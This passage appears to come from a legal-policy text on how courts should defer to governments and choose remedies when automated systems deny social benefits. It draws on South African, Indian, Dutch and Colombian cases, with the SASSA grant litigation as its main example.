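Asking a person to approve all 20 steps would bring back the 4.8-minute problem in a worse form. It makes more sense to require a human decision before the steps that hurt someone or are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment or closing a claim. The reviewer needs a record of the earlier steps and the data behind each, and the power to send the file back to the point where it went wrong. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) names traceability alongside human oversight as a new standard for automated administration, and human oversight of an agent is hardly possible without traceability.

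In SCHUFA, the judges went back from the bank's refusal to the score that had effectively caused it. A court could similarly trace an agent's steps to the one that settled the result and ask whether a person had any say at that point. In the example, that step was the match with the wrong taxpayer, and signing the closing letter would not have counted as oversight of it.

Some decisions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. In a Dutch class action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber's software sets the pay for every ride and assigns the driver without human involvement. Nobody could review each offer while a passenger waits. If the judges find that Article 22 applies, meaningful oversight would have to be closer to the Italian model, in which people approve the pay formula, monitor its effect on drivers'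 earnings and can change it. A driver who thinks the software underpaid her would still need someone with the power to review her rides and pay her the difference.

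## Deciding how far to defer to the government

A court that orders a government to provide real human oversight is usually ordering it to hire people. The government will object that its officials understand the system better than the judge does, and that parliament decides what they can spend. South African judges have heard such objections in social rights cases since the 1990s, and their response has depended largely on what the government could prove.

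### What judges defer to

The main reasons to defer to the government are its expertise, its limited budget and its democratic mandate, but each has limits. Expertise counts only if the expert has worked on the point in dispute. A tight budget means the state can't pay for everything, but not that it chose fairly whom to leave out. A democratic mandate covers the policies that ministers announced and defended, but a computer system may do something else in practice.

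In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) quotes the law professor Cora Hoexter's account of deference, which South Africa's highest courts have approved. On this account, judges should respect officials' expertise and financial limits, especially on questions with many connected parts. But they should defer only after weighing the effects of intervening, rather than by refusing to examine the officials' conduct.

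Twala also cites two rulings in which the Constitutional Court rejected arguments about money. In *Khosa* (2004), the state had excluded non-citizen permanent residents from several social grants. Estimates of the cost of including them ranged from R243 million to R672 million a year, so widely that the judges considered the calculation speculative. After setting aside the child grants, on which the state had already conceded, they found that even the higher figure would have raised spending on grants by less than 2 per cent. In *Blue Moonlight* (2011), Johannesburg said that it had no budget for housing a group of people facing eviction. The court replied that a city can't rely on its failure to budget for an expense if the law required it to plan for it.

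### Dialysis and nevirapine

Thiagraj Soobramoney was 41 and in the final stage of chronic kidney failure. He had paid for private dialysis until his money ran out, and then asked Addington, a state hospital in Durban, to treat him. Addington had 20 dialysis machines, some in poor condition, and each treatment took up a machine for six hours, including cleaning. The unit could properly care for about 60 patients but was treating 85. People whose kidneys could recover got dialysis automatically. People with chronic failure got it only if they were eligible for a transplant, and Soobramoney's heart disease ruled him out.

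Soobramoney's lawyers relied mainly on a constitutional clause that forbids refusing anyone emergency medical treatment. In *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)*, Chaskalson (1997) held for the Constitutional Court that the clause covers sudden catastrophes, such as a serious accident. Soobramoney needed treatment two or three times a week for the rest of his life, so his claim fell under the general right to health care, which depends on available resources. The court rejected the claim, saying it would be "slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith" by the politicians and doctors responsible, and Soobramoney died soon afterwards.

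That standard is very deferential, but the hospital had also produced good evidence. Saraladevi Naicker, a kidney specialist who had worked there for 18 years, gave the judges figures for patients, nurses and machines. Dialysis twice a week cost the state about R60,000 a year for each patient. The province had overspent its health budget by R152 million the year before and expected to overspend by R700 million that year. Only about 30 per cent of patients with chronic failure met the guidelines, and Naicker said that admitting Soobramoney would put some of those who did at risk. Soobramoney suggested that the unit stay open longer and pay overtime to nurses who were moonlighting elsewhere. The court answered that overtime would also cost money and that the machines were already wearing out. Soobramoney never argued that the guidelines were unreasonable or that the hospital had applied them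 unfairly.

The ruling has had many critics. Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, argue that the court's approach would be problematic if judges repeated it in later cases. According to *Harnessing the law to advance equitable cancer care in South Africa*, the ruling made it nearly impossible for patients to sue the state. The standard of rational decisions made in good faith is indeed easy to meet, and a hospital with weaker evidence might have met it too.

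Five years later the same court ruled against the government in a case about protecting newborn babies from HIV. Around 2000, some 80,000 babies a year were contracting the virus, and a drug called nevirapine could have protected 30,000 to 40,000 of them, according to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*. The government could have had the drug free for five years. But officials, citing worries about its safety, decided to supply it at only two pilot sites in each of the nine provinces, and these sites together served about 10 per cent of the population, as Baimu explains. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group that fights for access to HIV medicines, sued in August 2001.

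According to *A systematic review of factors affecting children's right to health*, the judges found that nevirapine worked and that its benefits far outweighed its harms, and they thought the state could easily create the extra capacity it needed. The Dullah Omar Institute's *Minister of Health and others v Treatment Action Campaign and others* reports that they accepted the government could keep studying the drug at the pilot sites, but not that this research justified delaying a full programme. The court ordered the government to make nevirapine available in public hospitals and clinics, provide counsellors and take reasonable steps to extend HIV testing. ESCR-Net cites an estimate that the judgment saved tens of thousands of lives.

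The evidence in the two cases differed most on who would lose if the claimant won. Every hour of dialysis for Soobramoney would have been an hour that somebody else with kidney failure could not have. Giving nevirapine to a mother outside the pilot sites did not deprive a mother inside them, because the drug was free and mother and baby needed only one dose each. The counsellors and tests did cost money, and the court made the state pay for them. Naicker described the unit she ran with uncontested figures, while the officials' worries about nevirapine were rebutted by evidence that it was safe enough and effective. Addington's guidelines excluded patients for a medical reason that a doctor could explain to them, whereas the pilot scheme excluded most mothers because of where they lived.

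Whether claims compete is a question of fact, and judges can often answer it. *Health, human rights and mobilization of resources for health* uses Soobramoney's case to argue that courts have no principled way to decide between competing claims, which may be true when two patients need the same machine.

Courts can also usefully ask whether meeting one person's claim to an AI right leaves less for others. A letter explaining one applicant's score doesn't stop other applicants from getting an explanation, so a claim to transparency is usually closer to the nevirapine case. An official who spends an hour reviewing one file can't spend that hour on another, so a claim to human oversight is closer to the dialysis case.

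### A grant that software checks every month

In May 2020 the South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, R350 a month for unemployed adults who had no other income. It was meant to last as long as the pandemic, but the government has kept extending it. The grant is now R370, roughly 20 US dollars, and about eight million people receive it. Since April 2022 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) has decided who gets it as follows:

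1. The applicant fills in an online form, which asks how she supports herself and how much money she received last month.
2. SASSA looks for her in government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil registration. A match may count as a sign that she has other income.
3. SASSA asks her bank how much money came into her account. If it was more than the income threshold, now R624 for the month, she doesn't qualify.
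4. If SASSA refuses her, she has 90 days to appeal online, but the rules did not let her submit new evidence.

SASSA repeats the checks every month. When a database and the bank disagreed, the bank prevailed.

allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) treats this as an AI system, but the judgment describes nothing more complicated than matching names and comparing deposits with R624. A judge therefore needed no technical training to understand it. The difficult questions were about money and scale.

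The April 2022 rules also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69 per cent of applicants in both months, so approvals fell because far fewer people applied.

It's hard to tell why they didn't apply. Officials changed the threshold and the way to apply at the same time, and they published the rules only on 22 April, so many people may have applied later. The minister then agreed to raise the threshold to R624 in a settlement with Black Sash, a human rights organisation. By March 2023 applications had recovered to 14 million, although people still had to apply online, so the online form probably explains only part of the drop. But SASSA's figures don't include the people whom the form shut out completely, so nobody can use them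 to count those people. SASSA approved only 8.3 million of the 14 million applications, or 59 per cent.

### The case for the government

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign by grant recipients and their supporters, took the government to court in 2023. The National Treasury joined the case and did most of the arguing for the state.

The government's argument about money was serious. The state expected a deficit of R321.6 billion in 2024/25 and already spent R250 billion a year on social grants. The campaigners wanted SASSA not to count one-off gifts, or money held for someone else, as income. The Treasury estimated that this would cost up to R60 billion a year, and said the money would have to come from other programmes because borrowing only delays taxation.

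The Treasury also defended the checks themselves, arguing that any sensible benefit system tries to keep out fraud and people who don't qualify. Someone who earns her living from casual work has no payslip, and the Treasury argued that bank records were the most reliable proof of her income. Without these records, SASSA might have to pay nearly everyone who applied, including people who don't need the money. An appeal could correct mistakes, and the state conceded in court that appeals should allow new evidence.

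SASSA also argued that the system was too large for officials to run by hand. Its lawyer, Herman van Eeden, told the appeal court in August 2026 that about 15 million people were on the system and that having officials process them would cause "administrative paralysis", as GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reported. The arithmetic supports him if he meant that officials would check everyone. Checking 15 million people every month, at five minutes each, would take 1.25 million hours a month, the full-time work of about 7,800 officials.

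### The case for the campaigners

The campaigners' best evidence included a 2021 report by a university research unit and a team from the National Treasury. The researchers noted that the unemployment data SASSA used was more than a year old. Because people in South Africa often move in and out of work, they estimated that SASSA was wrongly rejecting about 35 per cent of the people who qualified, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They made this estimate from the age of the data, before the 2022 rules, and nobody had checked a sample of cases to confirm it. But the parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the government did not contradict the grant applicants who described in sworn statements how they had lost money because of old records. The government's failure to contradict them counted against it, whereas in Amsterdam Uber had benefited when drivers failed to dispute its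 description of its fraud checks.

The bank check had a different fault, because it counted every deposit as the applicant's own income. If a woman's brother sent her R700 to pass on to their mother, the check would treat the money as hers, and she would lose the grant that month. If she shared her account with a relative, his wages would count as hers. SASSA had called the method a blunt instrument in its own reports.

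By the time of the court appeal, the campaigners put the databases' error rate at 33 per cent and said that SASSA's appeal system rejected 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A high rejection rate proves little by itself, since a tribunal that reviews good decisions will confirm most of them. But if a third of the people who qualify lose the grant through database errors, a working appeal system should correct far more than one case in a hundred. A tribunal that can't look at new evidence will mostly see the same outdated record that caused the refusal.

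The campaigners' strongest argument concerned the budget. Their lawyer, Jason Brickhill, accepted that the government may want to limit the number of recipients, but said it should do so openly by changing who qualifies. This matters because the democratic case for deference depends on voters being able to see what the government has chosen. The regulations entitled everyone with an income below R624 to the grant. If faulty checks then removed a third of those people, that was a policy no minister had announced and no voter could object to. Parliament might have been entitled to choose a smaller grant system, but a judge doesn't have to defer to a choice that nobody has openly made.

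Taken together, the two sides' figures show that the state would struggle to correct the errors, and also how much money the errors were saving it. If the estimate of 4.5 million wrongly rejected people still held, paying them R370 a month would add about R20 billion a year to the grant's cost, or about 60 per cent of its whole 2024/25 budget of R33.6 billion.

Neither side gave the court everything it needed. Twala's account of the state's case includes no figure for how much fraud the checks prevent. Without that figure, a judge can't compare the harm of paying people who don't qualify with the harm of refusing people who do.

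### The judgment of January 2025

Twala ruled for the campaigners on almost everything. He agreed that public money needs safeguards, but held that officials may not use them to reduce the number of eligible people who get paid. He found no good reason to make people apply online when other grants let them apply at an office. He dismissed as irrelevant the government's suggestion that someone without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or the local chief. SASSA was already piloting alternatives to the online form, which undercut its claim that they would waste money.

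He also found that the government kept the faulty checks to cut numbers and save money. That finding is probably easier to challenge on appeal than the rest, but the ruling didn't depend on it, because using a check that officials know to be inaccurate is unreasonable whatever their motive.

Twala deferred much more on the amount of the grant, saying that the court was no expert in budgeting and that it was not for him to tell the executive what to do about it. But he insisted on an explanation. The Treasury had said that any increase was unaffordable, and then the government raised the grant by R20 without telling the court where the money came from or why it had chosen that figure. The social development department, which was responsible for the policy, had left most of the defence to the Treasury, and it is harder for a court to defer to a department's expertise when the department doesn't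 use it to answer the case.

The order itself was as follows.

| Subject | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| Applications | People may also apply at SASSA's offices |
| Income | Only regular money from work, business or investments counts |
| Financial support | Only regular money that the person has a legal right to receive counts |
| Database and bank checks | Both invalid, with no replacement |
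| Appeals | People may submit new evidence |
| Budget limit | SASSA may not stop paying when the year's allocation runs out |
| Missing payments | SASSA must investigate and deliver a plan within four months |
| R370 grant and R624 threshold | Both invalid, with no new figures. The minister must deliver a plan to raise them within four months |

The entry on missing payments dealt with applicants whom SASSA had approved but not paid. Both sides agreed that this happened to 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants every month. The campaigners could also return to court if they were unhappy with how the government carried out either plan. They lost on one point, because Twala saw nothing wrong with asking applicants how they supported themselves.

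The order sensibly left the new amount to the minister, for the same reason that the Constitutional Court had declined to set a number of litres in *Mazibuko*. But it declared R370 invalid without specifying what SASSA should pay until the minister chose a new figure. It also removed both checks at once, so if it had taken effect immediately, SASSA would have had to assess millions of people from their own declarations and the questionnaire. South Africa's constitution allows a judge to suspend a ruling of this kind while the government repairs the defect, and this was a good case for doing so.

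A less drastic order could have let SASSA keep the bank check as a first filter but barred it from refusing anyone on that basis alone. An applicant with a suspicious deposit would get a message asking what the money was for, and an official would read her answer before SASSA decided. In March 2023 SASSA turned down about 5.7 million applications. If a tenth of those people had asked for an official to look again and each case had taken 15 minutes, SASSA would have needed about 900 officials, which is a lot but far fewer than 7,800.

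### The appeal

The government appealed, and almost nothing in the order has taken effect. In South African law an appeal normally suspends the judgment unless a court finds exceptional reasons to enforce it in the meantime. In the nevirapine case the first judge, Chris Botha, had granted interim relief, so his order did some good while the government appealed. Grant applicants have had no similar protection. Meanwhile, the Institute for Economic Justice, a party to the case, says in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury has pressed SASSA to use the same kind of checks for grants to children, older people and people with disabilities.

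The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, argued that Twala had not properly assessed the evidence on public finances and had told the government how to spend its money. *Sassa SRD grant* (Nemakonde, 2026) reports the argument at the hearing that the state "simply cannot afford to do more". Marcus put the cost of the campaigners' demands at between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the threshold rose.

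Brickhill replied that the Treasury had calculated the cost of the most expensive version. The R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of spending on grants. His clients wanted increases on roughly that scale. The department's 2023 proposals had included a grant of R430. For today's 8.5 million recipients, that would cost about R6 billion more a year, although a higher threshold would add recipients and increase the cost.

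Both sets of figures are arithmetically plausible, but they measure different things. Twala's order required the grant to rise but didn't say by how much, so each side could make its own estimate of the cost. Leaving the amount open lets the judge avoid setting the budget, but the appeal court then can't tell how much the order would cost.

The judges asked mostly about people who can't use the online system. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when the government had a better reason to keep people out of offices. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres, email assistance and community outreach. Van Eeden said an online system was the only practical way to handle so many applications.

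The argument from scale is not a good objection to this order. Brickhill explained that the requirement would apply only to new applicants, and only a minority of them would need it. Existing recipients would stay on the system. SASSA could keep its software and open a counter, which the kiosks suggest it has already partly done. The campaigners hadn't asked for officials to process 15 million people by hand, a demand that would have justified the warning of "administrative paralysis".

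The argument is stronger against the ruling on the checks. SASSA awards the grant one month at a time, so it has to verify millions of people within weeks, and the order took away its only means of doing so. An appeal court could reasonably uphold the right to apply in person and submit new evidence, while giving SASSA time to repair the checks.

The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is working on permanent income support to replace it. The Treasury has insisted that this work wait for the judgment, which is understandable because the ruling might force the department to rewrite the policy. But the Treasury is also arguing in court that judges should leave these choices to the government, and the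 deputy minister has blamed the delay on the court case in parliament.

### How much deference a claim deserves

A judge can't decide in advance how much to defer to a social security agency or a health department. A government may deserve a lot of deference on one point and little on another, as it did before Twala. These questions help a judge tell those points apart.

| Question | More deference | Less deference |
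|---|---|---|
| Has an expert studied this point? | A specialist gives figures for the actual system | A lawyer describes a general risk |
| Who loses if the claimant wins? | Other people with equally strong claims | Hardly anyone |
| What does the cost estimate cover? | The order that the claimant wants | The most expensive order anyone could imagine |
| Who chose to leave these people out? | A published rule excludes them | The rule includes them, but the system removes them |
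| Can the state make up for a mistake later? | It can repay the person with little harm done | The person goes hungry or falls ill meanwhile |
| What did officials do about known faults? | They investigated and changed something | They carried on |

The fifth question can't decide a case alone. In *Soobramoney*, the hospital did well on the first four but still refused the patient dialysis he needed to survive. When every choice does irreversible harm to someone, a judge has little basis for preferring her own choice to the government's.

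Courts have little reason to defer to the government on most transparency claims, because the agency already holds the information and judges are used to deciding whether an explanation makes sense. Real security risks are an exception, and a judge can examine those with something like Colombia's harm test.

When someone claims a right to human oversight, a judge might let the agency decide how many reviewers to employ but require it to show, with a sample of cases, that they catch mistakes. Staffing is largely a budget question, and a judge who picks a number is probably guessing, but an audit can establish how well the reviewers do their work. Similarly, a judge has no good reason to prefer one statistical method to another in the agency's software, but she can hold the agency to the error rate it promised when it bought the system.

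Private companies have a weaker claim to deference than governments do. Uber's managers, for example, aren't elected and don't have to divide a public budget between hospitals and grants. The company may still know more than the judge about fraud, and its claim to run its business as it likes deserves some weight. Otherwise, the reasons judges hold back from ruling against governments mostly don't apply.

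### Errors in both directions

Judges defer too much when they treat any technical doubt as reason enough to side with the government. The lower courts in Colombia did this with CoronApp when they kept its code secret because publication might "perhaps" help an attacker. Marcus's remark that no system is perfect could lead judges to the same mistake. It is true of every system, so it doesn't help a court decide whether this one is good enough. A judge can test her draft by substituting another agency's name. If the reasoning works equally well for tax software or traffic cameras, she hasn't examined the system in front of her.

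Another sign is a judgment that gives the total budget in billions but doesn't estimate how many people the system wrongly refused. The government's lawyers will always have the budget figure ready, but claimants usually have to get the number of wrongful refusals from the government. A judge who doesn't order its release may end up deferring to one side's calculations. In the grant case, the judge could have asked SASSA to call 1,000 randomly chosen refused applicants and find out how many actually had more than R624 to live on.

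Judges defer too little when they order something unworkable, for example by striking down a check without replacing it or setting a deadline without a basis. The government asked Twala for two years, the campaigners wanted plans within two months, and he chose four months. He explained why two years was too long for people who don't know where their next meal will come from, but not how he knew that four months would be enough. Officials who receive an impossible order will appeal or ignore it, and the claimants may end up with less than a modest order would have given them.

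The simplest protection is to make whoever says something is impossible show the calculation. If SASSA says that officials can't review refusals, the judge should ask how many people would request a review, how long each case would take and how many staff are free. SASSA may not know, since it has never offered such a review. The judge could then have it offer reviews in one province for three months and count how many people ask and how many refusals change.

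## Choosing the order

A judge who finds a violation must then choose an order, and orders differ mainly in how much they leave to the government. Twala's order in the grant case mixed approaches. He told SASSA how people could apply, struck down its bank check without replacing it, and left the size of the grant to a plan from the minister. The lightest order that works is usually best, because it is the easiest to justify and causes the least friction, but a judge often can't tell beforehand whether a light order will work.

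### A declaration, or an order for one person

A declaration is the lightest order. The court states that the government has violated a right and leaves the government to choose the remedy, as South Africa's Constitutional Court did in *Grootboom*. This works well when officials broke the law unknowingly and will fix the problem once told. In *Remedies and Institutional Support in Social Rights Litigation* (2025), Béchard-Torres points out that declarations often rest on the assumption that the state can respond well. He also cites research suggesting that *Grootboom* had its main effects over the longer term, which is plausible but did not help the families on the sports field.

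A court could declare that the imaginary city with the housing software violates its applicants' right to transparency by publishing only a leaflet. If the city had never thought about the matter, it might start sending proper letters within months. But if its supplier refused to explain the formula, the city would probably do little, since a declaration sets no deadline and carries no penalty.

An individual order gives the claimant something specific. Colombia's health insurers must pay for a list of treatments, but they commonly refused to fund some of them. When patients filed tutelas, judges ordered the insurer to pay. Béchard-Torres estimates that there were hundreds of thousands of these cases over two decades. They were comparatively easy to decide because the state had already promised the treatment.

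Someone with an AI right might ask a court for a document, as Upegui did with CoronApp's code, or for a new decision or a human review. Getting a document doesn't change the decision. A new decision will come out the same if the agency runs the same software on the same data, so the judge should specify what must change, for example by telling the agency to ignore a two-year-old employment record. An order for human review should give the reviewer access to the whole file and the power to reverse the result, because otherwise the agency can just have someone sign the original decision.

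The main weakness of individual orders is that they don't fix the system. If a program wrongly refuses 500 people a month and 20 of them sue, the other 480 still have no money, and the agency may find it cheaper to lose 20 cases than to repair the program. The legal scholar David Landau has also found that those who sue are often not the poorest. A court that keeps making the same individual order against the same agency probably needs a stronger one.

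### Ordering the two sides to talk

In *Occupiers of 51 Olivia Road, Berea Township and 197 Main Street Johannesburg* (2008), usually called *Olivia Road*, the city wanted to evict more than 400 people from two buildings it considered unsafe. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had allowed the eviction, provided that the city moved those in desperate need to a temporary settlement. At the Constitutional Court's hearing in August 2007, it emerged that the city had made no effort to talk to the residents before suing them. Two days later the court ordered both sides to "engage with each other meaningfully" and to report back by 3 October.

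The city and the residents asked for more time twice and signed an agreement on 29 October. The city promised to install chemical toilets and fire extinguishers, clean the buildings and close a lift shaft, all within 21 working days. The residents would then move to other buildings named in the agreement, at a rent calculated by a set method, while the city planned permanent housing in consultation with them. The court approved the deal a week after the signing.

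According to ESCR-Net (2009), more than 400 people moved without a forced eviction. In April 2009 the city was still finalising its plans for their permanent housing.

In its full judgment, the court said the city should use careful and sensitive staff for such talks. If frightened or vulnerable residents refuse to take part, the city has to make reasonable efforts before giving up. Residents may not insist on unreasonable demands. The city must also give the court a complete account of the talks, because secrecy defeats their purpose. The court answered the objection that the roughly 67,000 people living in unsafe inner-city buildings were too many to talk to by saying that large numbers make organised talks more necessary. The city could have begun the talks in 2003, when it adopted the strategy that made the evictions inevitable.

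The order probably worked because the city couldn't evict anyone without the court's permission. The residents also had lawyers, and the judges set a date and examined the result. Without that pressure, negotiation can turn into a formality. The Mail & Guardian criticised a later eviction in which the Cape High Court accepted that the authorities had met the standard from *Olivia Road*, although the residents insisted that no meaningful consultation had taken place. ESCR-Net adds that a settlement can let a court avoid a difficult question whose answer would have helped others in the same position.

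An order to negotiate suits AI rights questions that have several acceptable answers and an organised group on each side. A city and a tenants' association could agree on what a letter about a ranking should say, which languages it should be in, and who should answer calls about it. The judge would have to order disclosure first, since tenants can't bargain over a formula they have never seen. Negotiation is the wrong remedy for a claim with one right answer, such as that of a woman who needs her money back because an agency confused her tax record with someone else's and stopped her payments.

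### Striking down a rule, but not yet

A court can declare a rule invalid but delay the effect so that the state has time to replace it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did this in February 2010 when it rejected the calculation of the Hartz IV benefit. It left the old rates in force until the end of the year, because striking them down immediately would have removed the legal basis for paying millions of people. But it allowed people with unusual continuing needs to claim extra money directly under the constitution, without waiting for parliament.

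A suspension can fail if the government lets the time run out. In 2014 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the social security agency's contract with the company that paid out social grants was invalid, but suspended the ruling so that payments could continue. The agency still had no replacement ready in March 2017, shortly before the contract expired. The court had to extend the unlawful contract for a year because about 17 million grants depended on it.

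During the delay, a faulty system continues to harm people. If the benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 500 claims a month, a six-month suspension means 3,000 more wrongful refusals. If the judge makes the agency add reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors, 1,200 remain. She could reduce the harm further by barring the agency from refusing anyone on the suspect check alone. She should also specify what happens if the agency misses the date, because an agency that saves money through its errors otherwise has little reason to hurry. For example, she could require it to pay people based on their own declarations from then on.

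### Rules written by judges

Sometimes a court has no rule to strike down because the legislature never wrote one. In the 1990s, India had no statute specifically on sexual harassment at work. After the alleged gang rape of a social worker in a Rajasthan village, activists and NGOs petitioned the Supreme Court of India to protect all working women. In *Vishaka & Ors. Vs. State of Rajasthan & Ors* (1997), the judges wrote rules themselves.

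They drew on the UN convention on discrimination against women, which India had ratified, and the government's lawyer agreed to the text. It defined harassment and required employers to provide a way to complain. Where a complaints committee was necessary, a woman had to chair it and at least half its members had to be women. It also needed an outside member, from an NGO or similar body, to guard against pressure from senior managers. The committee had to report to the government every year. The rules would bind all workplaces until suitable legislation replaced them.

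An order like this takes effect quickly and protects people who would never sue. The government's consent also weakened the objection that judges were making law, though a minister's lawyer can't speak for parliament. But the results were poor. Fifteen years later, in *Medha Kotwal Lele and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2012), the Supreme Court of India found that there was still no statute in force and that some states seemed to have formed no committees. Others had one committee for the whole state. Some treated a committee's findings as only a preliminary investigation, so a woman who had proved her complaint might have to prove it again. The court gave the states two months to correct this and sent future complaints about non-compliance to the High Courts.

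Parliament finally passed a statute in 2013. Ten years later the Supreme Court found "serious lapses" in how the authorities were administering it (JURIST, *From Rhetoric to Results*, 2023). In August 2025 the Court ordered a survey of compliance in every district (Vasudevan, *Supreme Court mandates six week compliance survey for PoSH Act*, 2025). Employers neglected both the guidelines and the statute, so who wrote the rules probably mattered less than the lack of anyone checking on employers.

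A court could write similar interim rules for agencies that use software to refuse benefits. The rules could guarantee every applicant a minimum core of information, as in the housing example, and an appeal that accepts new evidence. An outside member on the review panel would do the same job as the one on an Indian complaints committee, and the annual report could include the number of refusals the panel reversed. But few courts have the power to issue such rules. The Supreme Court of India based its guidelines on an article of the constitution that empowers it to enforce fundamental rights directly. It added that the guidelines would count as law under a second article, which makes its rulings binding.

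### Twenty directions about a blink

In 2025 the Supreme Court of India used a similar method on a digital system. Banks and phone companies there must verify their customers' identity, a process known as Know Your Customer (KYC), and most now do it online. The software checks that the customer is a live person and not a photograph, often by asking them to blink. Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, could not blink, and her bank would not complete the check. After an outcry on social media, a bank executive offered to make an exception for her, according to ThePrint, but she then had the same trouble buying a SIM card. A court order against only her bank would not have solved that problem either.

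She and other survivors went to the Supreme Court, which heard their case with one brought by Amar Jain, who is blind. The authorities did not contest the complaints. On 30 April 2025 the Supreme Court of India (2025) held that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life, and issued twenty directions. These are the ones with the clearest lessons for AI rights:

- The central bank must tell firms to accept other signs of life than blinking.
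- Customers must still be able to complete the check on paper.
- Firms must undergo regular accessibility audits and include blind people when they test new apps.
- Where accessibility problems cause a rejection, "a designated human officer shall be empowered to override automated rejections".

The direction on human review is more specific than Article 22 of the GDPR because it gives the officer the power to overrule the software. But the direction doesn't set a time limit or specify what the officer must look at.

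The court also reached private banks through their regulators, so it didn't have to decide whether the constitution binds a bank directly. This route is useful for AI rights because judges disagree about how far social duties extend to companies. *Social Rights and Transformative Private Law* (Béchard-Torres, 2023) describes an approach that imposes positive duties only on firms that resemble the state. A bank or a credit agency might qualify, but a firm that sells hiring software probably would not.

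The order's weak point was supervision. The judges closed the case in the same judgment, set no deadlines and left the monitoring to the Reserve Bank of India, which was one of the defendants. The telecoms ministry acted within two weeks, but the Department of Telecommunications' *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025) only tells phone companies to comply and gives them a link to the judgment. The Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025) came out in August and tells banks to take "appropriate measures". Both regulators passed on the court's concrete instructions in wording nearly as vague as the broad rights those instructions were based on.

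The Reserve Bank also amended its KYC rules that month. A check for signs of life may no longer exclude people with special needs, and an officer must record the reasons for a rejection. These changes are progress, but recording a reason does less for a rejected customer than a review by a second officer who can reverse the decision.

Judges who may want to step in later need to say so in the order. In *Blue Moonlight*, South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered Johannesburg to house the occupiers. When they came back to have the order enforced, the court turned them away, partly because it had given no sign that it meant to oversee the order, according to the South African Government's *The occupiers of Saratoga Avenue versus City of Johannesburg Metropolitan Municipality*.

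The directions also leave people out. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied*, mentions labourers whose worn fingerprints no longer register and older people whose irises no longer scan. The judgment does not directly address either group, though he thinks it gives them a basis for future claims. Detailed orders often leave people out because judges write them around the parties to the case.

### Structural orders and the argument about strength

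A structural order requires the government to reform a whole system, usually by fixed dates and with reports to the court. India's right-to-food case is a well-known example. In 2001 the country had close to 50 million tons of stored surplus grain that the government had failed to distribute. The Supreme Court said that "mere schemes without any implementation are of no use" and, over the following years, turned food programmes into legal entitlements. It ordered states to identify poor families, issue ration cards, distribute their grain and provide school meals. Between 2001 and 2006 the school meals reached nearly 61 million more children. Béchard-Torres also credits a favourable political climate, but thinks the evidence shows that the court helped cause the increase.

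A court might order an agency like SASSA to update its databases, set up a review unit, reopen past refusals and publish its error rate every three months. Such an order can occupy the court for years. Colombia's T-025 ruling, on people displaced by violence, led to more than 250 further orders, and Béchard-Torres observes that judges who have run such cases are sometimes reluctant to take on another.

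Scholars have long argued about how strong a remedy should be. With a weak remedy, a court declares that a right has been violated and leaves the political branches to decide how to fix it. The American constitutional scholar Cass Sunstein admired *Grootboom* because it made the government attend to the people in greatest need without putting judges in charge of the housing budget. Mark Tushnet, in *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008), defended combining generous rights with weak remedies. If the legislature makes the final decision on how to meet a right, judges can more safely interpret it broadly.

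The objection to weak remedies is that they rely on the same officials who caused the problem and may leave the people who sued with nothing. Kent Roach and Geoff Budlender argued in 2005 that the choice of remedy should depend on why the government failed. If officials were inattentive, a declaration may be enough. If they lack competence, the court should make them plan and report back, and if they are defiant, it should give them detailed orders backed by penalties. This is the most useful answer in the debate because it turns a dispute about democracy into a question that evidence can settle. In Johannesburg, officials had never talked to the residents, and once the court made them, the two sides reached a reasonable agreement within two months.

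Béchard-Torres argues instead that in many of their best-known cases, the courts in India, South Africa and Colombia were supporting weak administrations. The Indian judges made officials carry out food programmes that governments had already announced, rather than designing a policy themselves. An order can therefore be very detailed and still deferential. Officials also find it awkward to attack a court for holding them to their own plans, and some welcome the help. In 2013, for example, Colombia's pension regulator asked the Constitutional Court to find that the regulator's own failings had created an unconstitutional situation.

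He accepts that this approach has drawbacks. The court says little about what the right guarantees, so people whom the official plan deliberately excludes gain nothing. Officials who obey an order may also claim that they have fully met the right. He proposes that judges state openly that the right goes further than the order.

Many complaints about automated systems fit his description. In the grant case, an order to repair SASSA's databases would support the government's own published income limit. But the argument assumes that officials want the policy to succeed. If Twala was right that the government kept the faulty checks to save money, it needed a deadline and a penalty more than support. The same is true of a company that profits from keeping its drivers uninformed.

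### Matching the order to the violation

| Violation | Order that usually fits | What the judge should add |
|---|---|---|
| Secret system | Disclosure to the claimant, or to everyone if the program is public and has fixed rules | A date, and an independent expert if the owner proves a need for secrecy |
| Nominal reviewer | A real review for the claimant, and a structural order if an audit shows that most reviews are nominal | The power to reverse results, and a second audit later |
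| Faulty data | Invalidity, suspended for a fixed time | A ban on refusing anyone on that data alone, and a plan to reopen past refusals |
| No appeal | Interim rules for appeals, or a direct order to one agency if the court can't write general rules | New evidence, and a time limit for answers |

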